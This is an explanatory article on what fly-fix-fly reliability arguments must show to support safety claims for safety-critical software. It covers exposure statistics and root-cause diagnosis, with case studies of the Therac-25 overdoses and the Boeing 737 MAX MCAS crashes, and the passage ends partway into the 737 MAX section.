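# Fly-fix-fly reliability arguments for safety-critical software: what they must show before they can support a safety claim

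## What a fly-fix-fly argument claims and what it has to prove

Fly-fix-fly is a way of making a machine safer by operating it, repairing the cause of each failure, and operating it again. The name comes from aviation, but the cycle is common wherever software controls equipment that can injure or kill people. A fly-fix-fly argument is the claim that a system is safe because engineers fixed the failures that occurred in operation and few have occurred since.

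In an invented example, an airport runs forty driverless baggage tugs. In their first year the tugs work a combined 100,000 hours, and twelve times a tug fails to brake for a person on the tarmac. After each incident the engineers find an explanation and change the software. The newest version then runs for 20,000 hours with no such failure, and the airport tells its regulator that the tugs are now safe.

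The airport may well be right, but its account combines several things that need to be distinguished. A failure is observable unsafe behaviour, here a tug that does not brake; in real operation or road testing, it is called a field failure. A fault is a defect in the software, its data or its requirements that causes a failure only when circumstances trigger it. The root cause is the fault, or set of faults, whose removal would prevent this failure and others of its kind, and failures that share a root cause form one failure type. If the tugs miss people who are crouching, the root cause might be a detection model trained without examples of crouching people. An update that makes the tugs recognise the orange vest in the incident report would leave that cause in place. A diagnosis is the engineers' claim that a given fault caused a given failure, and it can be wrong.

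A release is one fixed version of the software, including its trained models and calibration data. Exposure is the amount of operation a figure is based on, measured in hours, miles or demands (occasions when the system has to act). The airport has 120,000 hours of exposure in all, but only 20,000 on the release it wants to defend. A safety claim states that harm will stay below a given number of events per hour in stated operating conditions, so "the tugs are now safe" is not yet a safety claim. Such a claim is usually made in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

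### Where the phrase comes from

Before the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious hazards in the first design and corrected the rest during testing or use. According to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of a textbook, this trial and error became known in aviation as fly-fix-fly. It suited low, slow aircraft but not nuclear weapons or space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

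*An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) reports that four of the US Air Force's 71 Atlas F intercontinental missiles blew up in their silos during operational tests within eighteen months of the fleet entering operation. The Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilots, but it could not do so here because the missiles had none. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of his own component, so problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed.

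System safety, the discipline that followed, looks for hazards before flight. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces it to a general dissatisfaction with fly-fix-fly, and calls the replacement "identify-analyze-control". The handbook describes a fault in the PAVE LOW helicopter that, under fly-fix-fly, would probably have come to light only through a crash. A safety engineer studying the helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command it to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that two other aircraft used the same system and checked with their programmes. The Air Force then barred all three from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault.

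The sharply rising cost of each accident that engineers might learn from added to this pressure. In the mid-1950s the Air Force had more than 10 aircraft mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and lost around $100 million a year. By the late 1980s the rate was below 2, yet yearly losses were approaching a billion dollars.

The new method's effect on safety is harder to establish. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy aircraft with somewhat similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 material-failure accidents per 100,000 hours, while the F-14, whose airframe did have one, had 5.77. But the F-14 was also a newer design from a different contractor, and the agency concedes that the figures prove nothing. The military's case against fly-fix-fly therefore rests mostly on the losses that come from waiting for accidents, and much less on a measured comparison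 of the two methods.

### What operation finds that analysis misses

System safety still includes learning from use. Leveson considers learning from experience essential to all engineering, but objects that technology now often changes too fast for the experience to accumulate. Koopman (2024) complains that brute-force testing is still a pervasive argument for safety, yet his own definition of safety engineering includes both hazard analysis and feedback from the field.

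Analysis covers only the situations that somebody thought of. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that even with a perfect simulator, someone still has to decide which events to simulate. They use the term "edge case" for a rare situation that needs specific design attention and has not yet had any. Some edge cases look dramatic, such as an icy road in a tropical climate. Others look unremarkable to a human, such as a light haze that defeats the vehicle's perception. A test designer would not list the haze as a hazard, but a month of driving might reveal the problem.

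Operation also exposes faults that tests of single components cannot find. In Leveson's account of the Mars Polar Lander, every component worked as specified, and the problem was in the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines. Real use revealed this fault, but the spacecraft was lost in the process.

Koopman, Kane and Black accept fly-fix-fly as a practice and say it can improve safety. They think it works best on a system that rigorous engineering has already made nearly perfect, with fixes that do not substantially alter the design. They object to using it as an argument for safety. A year of repairs can be well worth doing and still provide poor evidence for a reliability figure.

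### The conditions

The list of what the argument must show comes from their conference paper, *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), which collects good and bad arguments they had seen in practice, mostly in safety cases for self-driving ground vehicles.

First, the developer has to find and fix the root cause of essentially all field failures. This is demanding because the failures that engineers cannot explain are the ones most likely to drop out of the record. Each fix also has to prevent other failures of the same type, not just a repeat of the same incident. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology, the US incident database shows that robotaxis still make a mistake the industry has known about for years, which is to keep moving after they hit a cyclist, a pedestrian or a pet. Because this pattern runs across the industry, it does not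 prove that any one company's fix failed, but it does show that closing one incident gives little assurance against the next.

The developer must also show that the diagnoses were right. Koopman, Kane and Black call this "no small thing", especially when the fix is to retrain a learned model, because retraining doesn't remove an identifiable defect. Rerunning the failed case provides less evidence than it seems to. The three cite what software testers call the pesticide paradox: once engineers have debugged a program until it passes a set of tests, it is free of the bugs those tests can find but may still fail on slightly different inputs. For example, a tug that now brakes in a replay of the incident may still fail to brake in a similar one, because its engineers wrote the fix with that replay in view.

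Operation must also have already exposed a high enough fraction of the failure types that a new one is unlikely to appear after deployment. The three authors expect this to be false for self-driving vehicles, because they expect failure types to have a heavy tail, with many types that are each rare but together carry much of the risk.

The fixes must not have introduced new faults, a problem that Koopman, Kane and Black call fault reinjection. In their view, it is not credible to assume without evidence that this did not happen.

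Finally, the developer should generally take no credit for experience gained before the last change that can affect safety-relevant behaviour. This follows from the previous rule, because the earlier hours belong to a different release and their relevance to the present one depends on what the change did. Changes to data count as well as changes to code. The paper attributes the crash of an A400M, a military transport aircraft, to corrupted calibration parameters.

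### Failures that never count

Koopman, Kane and Black's sharpest criticism is that a fly-fix-fly argument amounts to counting no failures, however many there were, as long as someone can tell a story about why each one was not reproducible or how a patch fixed it.

A developer could rightly reply that once a fault is gone, the failures it caused are little evidence about the future, and that counting them for ever would penalise people for making repairs. This explains why the argument feels so natural. But it justifies the discount only where the repair is real, which is what the conditions are there to establish. Without them, the airport with twelve failures and twelve explanations reaches the same conclusion about its tugs as one with a hundred and twenty of each, so no number of failures could count against the tugs.

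The failure count can also be too low before anyone discounts a failure. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) describes how failures with small consequences tend to go unreported. Reporting takes effort, the system keeps running, and redundancy (a second sensor, a backup computer) usually keeps the incident mild. The unreported failures are then the ones in which a single remaining layer of protection prevented harm. If airport staff step out of the way of a slow-braking tug and get on with their work, the 20,000 hours recorded as failure-free may include failures that nobody reported.

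### A sum for the future failure rate

The conditions fit into one line of arithmetic. If failure types are distinct and each is rare, their rates add up, and the rate at which the current release will fail is

future failure rate = known types left unfixed + known types only partly fixed + unseen types + new faults

Suppose that six of the tugs' twelve failures came from types that the engineers did remove. Two more happened in low sun; the engineers could not reproduce them but closed the reports anyway, so that type still causes two failures per 100,000 hours. The other four involved crouching people, and the fix catches half of such cases, which leaves another two. Suppose also that there are thirty more types that nobody has seen yet, each causing a failure about once in a million hours. These add three failures per 100,000 hours. If one of the updates also introduced a fault that adds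 one more, the fleet has eight failures per 100,000 hours, or eight a year, even though every incident report is closed. A fleet with that failure rate would still have about a one in five chance of running for 20,000 hours without a failure.

Only the first two terms concern observed failures. A wrong diagnosis affects these terms, because a failure type recorded as fixed, and so assumed to contribute nothing, has not been fixed. The third term is what the Air Force Safety Agency calls unidentified risk, which its handbook describes as real, important and not measurable. The fourth comes from the repairs themselves. Better incident reports will not bound the third or fourth term, so a developer needs other evidence. The obvious candidate is a long failure-free run of the final release.

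### What a run without failures proves

A major advantage of such a run is that it tests the whole sum at once, so nobody needs to know which term is large. The question is then how long the run must be.

Assume that the release fails at a constant rate λ per hour, and that failures are independent of each other. The probability of seeing none in an exposure of T hours is then e^(−λT). The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean run is, by convention, the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

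e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

This is the 95% upper bound. For the tugs, with T = 20,000 hours, it is 0.00015 failures per hour, or up to fifteen failures a year for a fleet that works 100,000 hours a year. The tugs had twelve failures in the first year. The failure-free run does not even establish that the repairs made the tugs better, because a run like this would occur about 9% of the time at the old rate.

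Turned round, the rule gives the exposure that a claim requires.

| Claimed maximum failure rate | Failure-free hours needed on one release | Time for 1,000 units running day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | about 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | about 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | about 340 years |

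Koopman, Kane and Black work the same calculation for cars. In 2016 the United States had 1.18 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one per 85 million miles. To be 95% sure of matching that, a self-driving car needs 255 million miles without a death. If one death occurs along the way the total rises to 403 million, and with two it rises to 535 million. (The general formula multiplies the target mean by half the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of failures. For r = 0 that gives back the factor of 3.)

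The formula depends on several assumptions. One is that the exposure resembles the operating conditions in the claim. Forty tugs collect 20,000 hours in about ten weeks, but if those weeks fall in summer, none of the hours include snow. Another is independence, which is doubtful because every unit runs the same software with the same faults. Koopman, Kane and Black list events that affect a whole fleet at once, such as a leap second, a blizzard or Halloween costumes. Such events also undermine fly-fix-fly's implicit assumption that a new fault will cause only about one loss before engineers can issue the repair, since a fault triggered by a date could affect every vehicle on the same day.

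### Why the numbers are out of reach for the most critical software

The classic treatment of the problem is Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, had in mind systems such as flight controls, which are customarily required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per flight.

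Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. A program either meets its specification or does not, and its faults are present throughout its life. But its inputs arrive in a partly random order, so its faults cause failures at random times. They then consider a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or a mean of ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

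Perhaps a developer could avoid these waits by using the whole history of failures and fixes, rather than only the failure-free run after the last fix. Reliability growth models, which express the fly-fix-fly argument mathematically, are designed to do this. They fit a curve to the improvement in reliability as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate it to the version that has just received the latest fix.

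Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second needs a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, some eleven orders of magnitude lower. According to the fitted curve, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level. Each bug is rarer than the one before and so takes longer to appear, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. These estimates assume that a curve fitted to a handful of early bugs holds perfectly all the way down to the required probability.

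Testing can support a numerical reliability claim for some systems. Butler and Finelli's formulas give an average test time of only about 1.3 years for a system that takes one input a day and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input. They set such systems aside because these are usually not real-time systems. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Whether testing is feasible depends just as much on the target failure rate. A modest fleet can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours, and a developer who needs no more than that can ignore most of the pessimism in this literature.

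### Starting the count again

These figures each apply to one release, but a fly-fix-fly programme is a sequence of releases. Koopman, Kane and Black say that a developer who relies on field testing alone to show that a fix introduced no new fault must restart the count of test hours from zero after every fix. Butler and Finelli describe the same dilemma in terms of reliability models. A team that leaves the last failure uncorrected can treat the whole exercise as an ordinary test of the final version, but a team that corrects it has a new version with no test history and must trust the model's extrapolation.

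Restarting the mileage count after a repair can leave the repaired car further from certification than a car with a known lethal fault. Suppose that a self-driving car has its first fatal failure after 200 million miles. If the developer leaves the software alone and counts the death, the total requirement becomes 403 million miles, so 203 million remain. If the developer repairs the fault, the count restarts and 255 million remain. Nobody would recommend keeping the fault, but the example shows that the rule measures evidence rather than safety. It also shows why developers find the rule so hard to accept.

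How many miles restarting adds depends on how safe the system was to start with. A car whose true rate is exactly one death per 85 million miles, and whose repairs leave that rate unchanged, needs on average about 1.6 billion miles to complete an unbroken run of 255 million. A car that is ten times safer needs about 300 million, hardly more than the minimum. Restarting adds few miles for software that almost never fails but prohibitively many for software that needs frequent repair, which fits the remark that fly-fix-fly works best on a nearly perfect system.

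Restarting the trial with each release still allows a pass by luck. A release whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests ten such releases in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A regulator who sees a clean run on the tenth release should therefore ask for the results of the other nine.

### Arguments that add engineering analysis

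Koopman, Kane and Black allow one way to avoid restarting the count of test hours after an update, which is a hybrid argument where rigorous engineering analysis supplies some of the evidence that field testing cannot. If the airport's engineers can demonstrate that an update touched only the route-planning code, and that nothing in this code can delay braking, some of the earlier hours on the brakes may still count, provided the analysis is good enough to justify including them.

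Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, gives a version with numbers, which he credits to Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Zhao. He argues that confidence that failures are very rare cannot come from failure data alone, but also requires some confidence, based on how engineers built and checked the software, that it has no faults. With that confidence, a short record supports a stronger forecast than it would alone. A new aircraft type enters service with few planes, so the first forecast has to cover only about six months of light use, and flight tests are enough for that. Those six months then support a forecast for the next six, with more planes in the air. If a problem appears, the operator can ground the fleet and fix the problem, as happened with the Boeing 787.

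A simplified calculation shows that most of the confidence can come from analysis done before the first flight. Suppose that analysis gives a 90% chance that the software has no faults, and that any fault would cause failures at whatever rate makes the forecast worst. With no operating experience, the chance of getting through the coming period without a failure is at least 90%. That lower bound rises to about 93% after failure-free operation for a tenth as long as the coming period, and to about 97% after failure-free operation for the same length of time.

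This is a problem for a fly-fix-fly argument because the system has already failed. Once the old release has shown a fault, nobody can hold a 90% belief that it was free of faults. To hold that belief about the new release, we need proof that the repair was correct and a reason to think that the process that let the first fault through did not let others through. Twelve braking failures in a year are evidence about that process, even if the engineers have correctly fixed every one.

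## Therac-25: a repair made for a cause that was never confirmed

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals. After the second overdose, AECL named a likely cause and changed the machine. It told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

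The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators, and had to infer much of what they report about AECL's software development.

The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, it spread the electrons with magnets and sent them straight into the patient. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which required a beam current about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror and a light for aiming, and the beam was supposed to stay off. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to one of her textbooks, that the basic hazard of such a machine is an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong place. An earlier model, the Therac-20,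 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL left many of them out and relied on software, which read the turntable's position from three microswitches.

### The Hamilton accident

On 26 July 1985 a woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. After five seconds the machine stopped and displayed "H-tilt" and "no dose". It had only paused, so the operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, which was normal practice. The same thing happened four more times before the machine locked the operator out. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it. The patient had felt a burning sensation in her hip, and an AECL technician later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

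AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected that a microswitch had failed briefly, so they wired in the error conditions they assumed were necessary to cause it. They found that an error in one of the three position signals could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position. A locking plunger could also extend while the turntable was well out of place, giving a second false indication of position. AECL changed the position signals so that a single switch failure would not make the position ambiguous, and added a software check that tracked the turntable's movement.

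These weaknesses were worth fixing. But the experiment showed only what could happen if a switch failed, and gave no evidence that one had failed on 26 July. AECL's quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were inconclusive. In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company conceded that it could "only suspect" the cause. It nevertheless told hospitals that the repair had improved safety by five orders of magnitude.

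Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from multiplying a typical failure probability for a microswitch, about one in 100,000, into the probabilities for the other interlocks. That calculation can describe the whole machine only if the switch caused the overdoses, and the uncertainty about that dominates the result. If the engineers were 90% sure of their diagnosis and the repair completely removed the suspected cause, there would still be a 10% chance that the repair changed nothing, so the expected rate of overdoses would fall only to a tenth of its old value. For an expected improvement of 100,000 times, they would have needed to be at least 99.999% sure.

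A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a safeguard that depended less on the diagnosis, a potentiometer that would verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. The Canadian radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock in November 1985, and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986, citing four further incidents with the turntable at Hamilton. AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

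### Yakima and Tyler

The hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modifications in September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped reddening on her hip after treatment. The staff suspected her heating pad, X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They eventually recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had just assured them, falsely, that the machine was now safer by five orders of magnitude.

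In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, was having his ninth treatment when the Therac-25 stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the prescription. The operator pressed "P" and the machine fired again. The patient had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and died five months later. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and AECL suggested that an electrical fault might have shocked him. An independent firm checked this theory and found no sign that the machine could give a patient a shock. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, although nobody could explain what had happened. Four days later it overdosed a second man, who died within three weeks.

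The sixth overdose happened at Yakima in January 1987, when a patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

### Two faults in the software

The Therac-25 ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. Leveson and Turner found no real synchronisation between these tasks. This allowed race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which tasks happen to read and write the same data. One such race condition occurred at Tyler.

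1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine loaded the X-ray settings for the beam and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electron and returned to the command line. A delay routine should have noticed the edit. But it looked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its own first pass.
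4. Another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, saw that entry was marked complete and moved on. The mark meant only that the cursor had once reached the command line.

The beam now had X-ray settings and the turntable was in the electron position. No check compared the two.

The fault behind the 1987 Yakima accident was in a later part of the program. While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable each time. Another routine checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position. The full beam came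 on with neither the X-ray target nor the spreading magnets in place. AECL corrected the fault by assigning the variable a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

Better microswitches could not have removed either fault. At Tyler the turntable was where the program had sent it, so even perfect switches would have reported a correct position while the beam settings were wrong. At Yakima the switches could detect that the turntable was in the wrong position, but the program skipped the check on the pass that led to the overdose. The Yakima machine had received the switch repair before both of its overdoses.

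Both faults also needed precise timing, which explains how they survived so much use. If an operator's keypress is equally likely to fall on any pass, the counter fault appears on average once in 256 tries, and a tester needs about 765 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had been failure-free and on a single release, they would have supported only a claim that the software failed no more than about once in 900 hours.

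### What a diagnosis needs

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the Tyler fault without waiting for AECL. After the second accident he took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated the sequence until Malfunction 54 appeared, and worked out that it depended on the speed of the editing. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. The next day an AECL engineer rang to say he could not reproduce it. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

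Reproducing a failure is the most direct evidence about its trigger, but a diagnosis should also account for everything else observed. The race condition does this well. It explains why an experienced, fast-typing operator triggered the fault twice while two engineers failed to reproduce it in a day of tests. The resulting beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers that measured the dose, which explains both the low reading and the frying sound that the second patient heard. The electric shock theory might have explained what the first patient felt, but it did not obviously explain a message about the dose.

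A good diagnosis also makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. The shock theory made one, which failed. If the race condition was the cause, slow editing would be harmless, and AECL's engineer confirmed this by accident. There should also be trouble in the Therac-20, which shared some of the code. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began to use it. He traced this to certain unusual editing sequences that triggered the same fault. Nobody had been hurt because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off. The microswitch theory predicted that overdoses would stop after September 1985. They did not, but the hospital and AECL attributed the next one to something other than the machine.

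The last test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the failure stops, then restore it and see whether the failure returns. Restoring the cause matters most for intermittent failures, which often stop by themselves. The test is easy to run on software, because engineers can repeat the same timed keystrokes on the old and new releases with no patient in the room. AECL had poor evidence even that its Tyler repair stopped the failure. In 1987 an FDA reviewer found that the test data appeared to prove that the fix did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test.

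A diagnosis can be strong without passing all of these tests. AECL's investigators could not reproduce the second Yakima overdose, but the hospital's physicist exposed a film with the turntable in the mirror position and got a pattern that appeared to match the film accidentally left under the patient. A counter fault in the code explained how the beam could come on in that position. This is much better evidence than AECL had for the microswitch failure, because a one-byte counter is certain to overflow and the switch failure was only a conjecture. The cause of the Hamilton accident remains unknown. An FDA official thought it was probably the counter fault, and Leveson and Turner also think a software error is likely but say there is no way to determine which one.

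They would object to giving diagnosis so much weight. In their view, fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe, because there is always another bug. The record supports them on this point. The Tyler diagnosis was correct, but it did not cover the counter, and a correct repair reduces only the part of the future failure rate due to known failure types. After the second Yakima overdose, an FDA director wrote that AECL's plan could reasonably be expected to correct the Tyler deficiencies, but that he could not be confident about the whole machine. The FDA required hardware protection as well. The final design included both a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever fault had caused it, and the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had wanted. On its own, the potentiometer would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose but not those at Tyler,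 where the turntable's position matched the prescription.

### When a failure will not repeat

Teams sometimes have to decide what to do about a failure that never recurs under test. The US space industry meets this problem often because it cannot retrieve most of its satellites. In *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide*, Duphily (2014) uses the term "unverified failure" for a failure that engineers cannot trace to either the equipment or the test gear, and warns that if the failure does not recur after a remedy, that does not prove the remedy worked. In one example, a processor box reset itself without a command and then ran for 960 hours without another reset. An expert agreed that a capacitor was the most likely cause. By the rule from the previous section, a run of that length without a reset rules out only failure rates above about one per 320 hours.

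Under the guide, the team should usually replace everything under suspicion. If it doesn't, it needs independent reviewers to accept the risk, and they must be more senior the worse the possible outcome. Replacement works better for capacitors than for software, because every copy of a program contains the same fault.

Finding a defect is also weak evidence that it caused the accident, because a close search of any complex machine will probably find defects, as it did at Hamilton. Investigators may nevertheless be tempted to stop at the first one. Duphily describes an investigation into a type of reaction wheel, a device that turns satellites, after two programmes had reported problems by 2007. The team found what looked like a design flaw and concentrated on it, partly because of cost and schedule. Further failures showed that this was the wrong root cause, and a second investigation had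 not fully explained the problem by 2014.

A team in this position can claim only that it has excluded certain causes and that a separate safeguard limits the harm if the failure returns, not that the failure is gone. The same distinction arose when NASA engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software in a study of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted its Secretary, Ray LaHood, as saying that there was "no electronic-based cause" for the high-speed cases. But according to The Legal Examiner, a law blog, NASA's own report stated that the absence of proof against the throttle electronics "does not vindicate the system".

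A numerical claim must therefore still count the unexplained failure, which raises the exposure needed by 58%, as in the earlier self-driving car example. This extra exposure is a modest burden compared with the consequences of being wrong about the repair.

In *The Therac-25*, a review written 24 years after the original article, Leveson (2017) is more sceptical of such numbers in general. She reports that somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years. She prefers the rule of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only statements that can be verified by observation, measurement or test. Under that rule, AECL could have reported its change to the switch logic but not its claim that the machine was 100,000 times safer.

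### Failures that people reported and others dismissed

Another patient had received an overdose in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, before the Hamilton accident. She told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. The patient sued that autumn, but AECL did not investigate at the time. It later told the FDA that it had received no report of the incident before March 1986, although it acknowledged "some rather odd questions" from the physicist.

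By late February 1986 there had been three overdoses. Yet AECL wrote to Yakima that month that the machine could not have caused the patient's injury, giving as one reason that there had apparently been no similar cases. Hager said that after the first Tyler accident, AECL's staff also told him they knew of no overdoses. This reasoning is circular, because if each hospital is told its case cannot be real because there are no others, the count stays at zero however many cases there are.

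The machine also gave many smaller warnings. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days it produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions. An operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her instructors had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Given this, pressing "P" was a reasonable response to Malfunction 54. The frequent warnings also made a serious failure look much like the routine ones that nobody investigated.

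Leveson and Turner argue that the first phone call from Marietta should have started an extensive investigation. At the time, US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Leveson and Turner cite a study by Congress's audit office that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

If a failure has probability q of reaching the developer's records, T hours without a recorded failure count as only q × T hours of operation in which every failure would be recorded. At a reporting rate of 1%, the baggage tugs' 20,000 hours without a recorded failure would count as 200, and would rule out only failure rates above about one in 67 hours.

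## Boeing 737 MAX: how deep a root cause goes, and flying while the fix is prepared

The Boeing 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017. Two crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a much better diagnosis than AECL ever had of the Hamilton accident, but they still had to decide how much of the cause to repair and whether airlines should keep flying the aircraft until the repair was ready.

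### How one sensor brought down an airliner

The MAX has larger engines than the 737 it replaced, mounted higher and farther forward. According to an FAA review summary (2020), these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual situations, such as when the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

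On 29 October 2018 one of the sensors on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. MCAS added each command to the last, regardless of the stabiliser's position. Eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

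### Which cause was the root cause?

A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor before technicians fitted it to the aircraft. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. The crew of that flight landed safely but made an incomplete entry in the defect log, and nobody corrected the fault.

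The investigators named nine contributing factors, as Molloy reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). They defined a contributing factor by what would have changed without it, according to an extract published by World of Aviation. Many things can pass that test for a single crash. To name a root cause, engineers also have to decide how broad a group of failures its removal should prevent, such as only those caused by badly calibrated sensors, or every false command to the stabiliser.

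Some of the possible root causes lie in how Boeing assessed the design. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account. It describes a presentation that Boeing gave the FAA seven weeks after the crash. Boeing's engineers had finished analysing single and multiple failures before they changed MCAS during flight tests, and they did not repeat the analysis afterwards. The hazard table still gave the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it. They had judged repeated MCAS activation to be no worse than a single activation.

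Boeing told the FAA that none of this broke the rules, and the FAA agreed in early 2019. If they were right, the rules were part of the problem, because better compliance would not have been enough to prevent the crash.

The table compares possible fixes at each level. It tests them against the Ethiopian crash, which also began with a false reading from one sensor, and against a flight-computer fault that Boeing and the FAA found later.

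| Level of cause | Fix | Would it have prevented the Ethiopian crash? | Would it have covered the flight-computer fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated sensor | Independent check after each repair | Only if that sensor had the same fault | No |
| Reliance on one sensor | Compare both sensors and block MCAS if they disagree | Yes | No |
| Repeated activation without a limit | One activation per event, and a limit on stabiliser movement | Very probably | Probably not, as the false command need not come from MCAS |
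| Pilots not prepared for the failure | Revised procedure | No: the FAA had already required one | Uncertain |
| Design that needs a prompt response from pilots | Detect and stop false commands automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Hazard assessment not revised | Repeat it after each design change | Possibly, if engineers had acted on it | Possibly |

Fixing a deeper cause prevents more failures but is usually harder to verify. A technician can check a sensor by holding its vane at a known angle and reading the output. No comparable test can show whether a company will revise its next hazard assessment. Large changes to flight software also take longer and create more opportunities for new faults. The shallow fixes were therefore worth making too, as long as nobody took them as proof that the deeper causes had been fixed.

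### The case for continuing to fly

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser (one that moves when it should not). The agency described this as an interim measure while Boeing changed the software.

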